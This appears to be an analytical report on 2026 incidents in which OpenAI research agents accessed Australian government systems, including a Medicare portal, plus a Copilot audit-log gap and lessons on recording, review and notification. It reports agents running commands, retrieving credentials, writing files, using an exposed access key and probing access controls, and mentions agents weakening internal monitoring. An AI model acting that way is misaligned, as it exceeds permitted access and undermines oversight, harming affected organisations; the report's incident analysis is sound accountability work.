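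The government waited 84 days from 18 June for the email. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), the company delayed reporting the incident because it wanted to give a full account, but now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

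Albanese called the incident unacceptable and criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. He ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). After OpenAI apologised, he told reporters that the company had been constructive and open since the disclosure (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee and said, "We also should have handled our response better" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

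#### What the agent wrote and took

Albanese said on 24 September that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated this as an uncorroborated allegation because OpenAI had so far publicly mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. A day later, Martin's *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) suggested that the "files" might have been ordinary charts. Since at least 2018, the portal had saved a temporary image each time a visitor requested a chart.

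The later documents support Albanese on the main point. OpenAI's private email of 10 September had already told Services Australia that the model created a small test file and read it back. A chart image doesn't fit that description, although the agent's requests may have produced charts as well. OpenAI's two accounts also differ from each other:

| | Email of 10 September | Account of 28 September |
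| --- | --- | --- |
| Files read | Parts of program files and settings, and a list of files | Internal files |
| Files written | A small test file | Files, with no number given |
| Credentials | No evidence of access | Retrieved |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | Not accessed |

The change on credentials is the most serious, because an agency that believes nobody took its passwords has less reason to replace them. OpenAI may have found the credentials later, or the email may have covered only people's passwords, not the service's own. Either way, the "no evidence" statement stood for 18 days. The claim about patient records has held up so far, and the government also says it has found no sign that the agent reached personal information. But OpenAI is more careful in its longer description of the incident than in its summary, saying only that the review "to date" found no evidence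 of access to medical records. The careful wording is better, given what happened with the credentials.

#### Whether the agent bypassed controls

According to Albanese, the agent got around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests. Martin questions this, citing archived copies of the portal's code which show that it admitted visitors as guests without a password and directed them to a part of the service that needed no login. On this reading, the agent may have just gone where the site sent it. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense.

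The archived code is good evidence that the agent didn't need to break a login, but it doesn't show that an ordinary guest could do everything the agent did. According to OpenAI's account, the model ran commands and retrieved credentials, which a public statistics tool shouldn't allow, and Services Australia's staff confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. The archived copy also dates from April 2025, 14 months before the incident, and the site may have changed since. Martin was writing before OpenAI published its fuller account. Most likely, the site was open to guests, as Martin found, and the agent then went well beyond what guests were meant to be able to do.

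The agent's activity log and the portal's server log could probably settle both disputes. The activity log should contain the command that created each file, and the server log should contain the refusals that Albanese described, if there were any, and the requests that followed them. Martin reported on 25 September that neither side had released the agent's logs, and they still appear to be unpublished as of early December. The documents from 23 November are emails and text messages, and OpenAI's September account describes events in its own words. OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence" in its first email, so the agency may have seen records that the public hasn't.

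#### Other websites

OpenAI's list on 28 September included three other Australian organisations. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the agent received settings, logs and other technical data through a public mapping tool. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they downloaded what appears to have been public material and failed to get past access controls.

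OpenAI told reporters that the Institute's case didn't meet its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That description fits the downloads but not the failed attempts. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent turned to the Medicare portal immediately after failing at the Institute. A threshold based only on successful access would therefore leave out the earliest warning in the case.

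The first list of affected systems was also too short. By October, Bot Mutiny was reporting a sixth Australian government site. The same thing had happened in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

Anthropic told the October hearing that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. How reassuring this is depends on how many runs the transcripts cover and whether they include everything the agents' tools did.

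### The missing entries in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, normally adds an entry to the customer's audit log when it opens a file for a user. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging that it had opened the file. An employee leaving for a competitor could have used Copilot to read confidential files without the log recording the access. Users could also have caused the gap by accident.

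Korman reported the fault, and Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it in August. Microsoft told Korman that it wouldn't issue a public vulnerability number because customers received the fix automatically. It also had no plans to notify customers. Korman objected that companies use these logs for investigations and legal disputes and needed to know that some were incomplete.

Korman has the better argument here, because repairing the log doesn't fill its old gaps. Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a fault whose danger ends with the repair, but someone investigating a leak from early 2025 still can't treat a missing entry as proof that Copilot never opened a file. The user's saved conversation with Copilot, if it still exists, might contain the summary.

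### Recording, review, access and notification

These incidents went wrong at different points, and more telemetry helps with only some of them.

| What failed | Example | Would better telemetry have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording: the event never entered the log | Copilot's missing entries | Yes |
| Review: nobody read the record in time | OpenAI's delay of up to 55 days | Partly, if it had raised an alert |
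| Access: people who needed the record couldn't read it | Limits on the Hugging Face investigators | No |
| Notification: people who knew didn't tell those affected in time | OpenAI's further delay of 29 days | No |

#### Recording

OpenAI's records of the Medicare run seem to have been fairly good, since its staff could still work out the agent's task, the files it read and the test file it wrote nearly two months later. The revised finding about credentials could equally be due to a gap in the records or a hurried first reading of them. We don't know how good Services Australia's records were, because nothing from the server has been made public.

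#### Review

OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to look back through what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At that scale, nobody reads a record unless something flags it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. This is plausible, because it is unusual for an agent researching skin medicines to run commands on a government server, but it is OpenAI's own judgement, made after the event. OpenAI has since disclosed cases in which its agents weakened its internal monitoring. It has also replaced live internet access in these research environments with saved copies of web pages, which would probably do more to prevent a repeat than any alert.

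Services Australia didn't notice the breach either. If the portal repeatedly refused the agent, as Albanese said, the portal's log may have contained warning signs from the first morning.

#### Access

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let outside investigators examine some of its records. Representative Casar's office complained that the investigators had six days of supervised access, didn't see all of the models' output, and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI set the terms and provided data on a single week. Both offices objected to the limits, though their accounts of the period differ. By Casar's dates, the period began eight days after the agent reached the Medicare portal, so those records couldn't have revealed that breach.

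People without access to a company's records sometimes find other evidence. In September, the nonprofit research lab Transluce used public records from a website-scanning service to show that agents had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. Transluce linked the activity to groups of agents that researchers had previously attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI told Martin that much of this activity overlapped with cases already under review. Such public records can show that something happened, but they are too incomplete to replace the company's own.

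Services Australia took 12 days to contact OpenAI, although OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email. The agency spent some of that time confirming the vulnerability, which OpenAI's records might have helped it do faster.

#### Notification

By 12 August, OpenAI knew enough to write the incident up internally, so better records would not have shortened the next 29 days. Other cases suggest that this was not a single lapse. OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion five days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, until Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

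The Australian government also lost time. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the warning took about nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A public inbox that staff check once a day is a poor place for a company to report that its own agent has been inside the server, though it is reasonable for tips from strangers.

Much of this is easy to fix in advance. A firm whose agents use other organisations' systems can keep a list of those organisations' security contacts, with phone numbers, and test it once a year. It can also set a deadline, perhaps 72 hours from the first credible suspicion, and send whatever it knows by then. OpenAI waited because it wanted to give a full account, but the email it eventually sent still had the credentials wrong.
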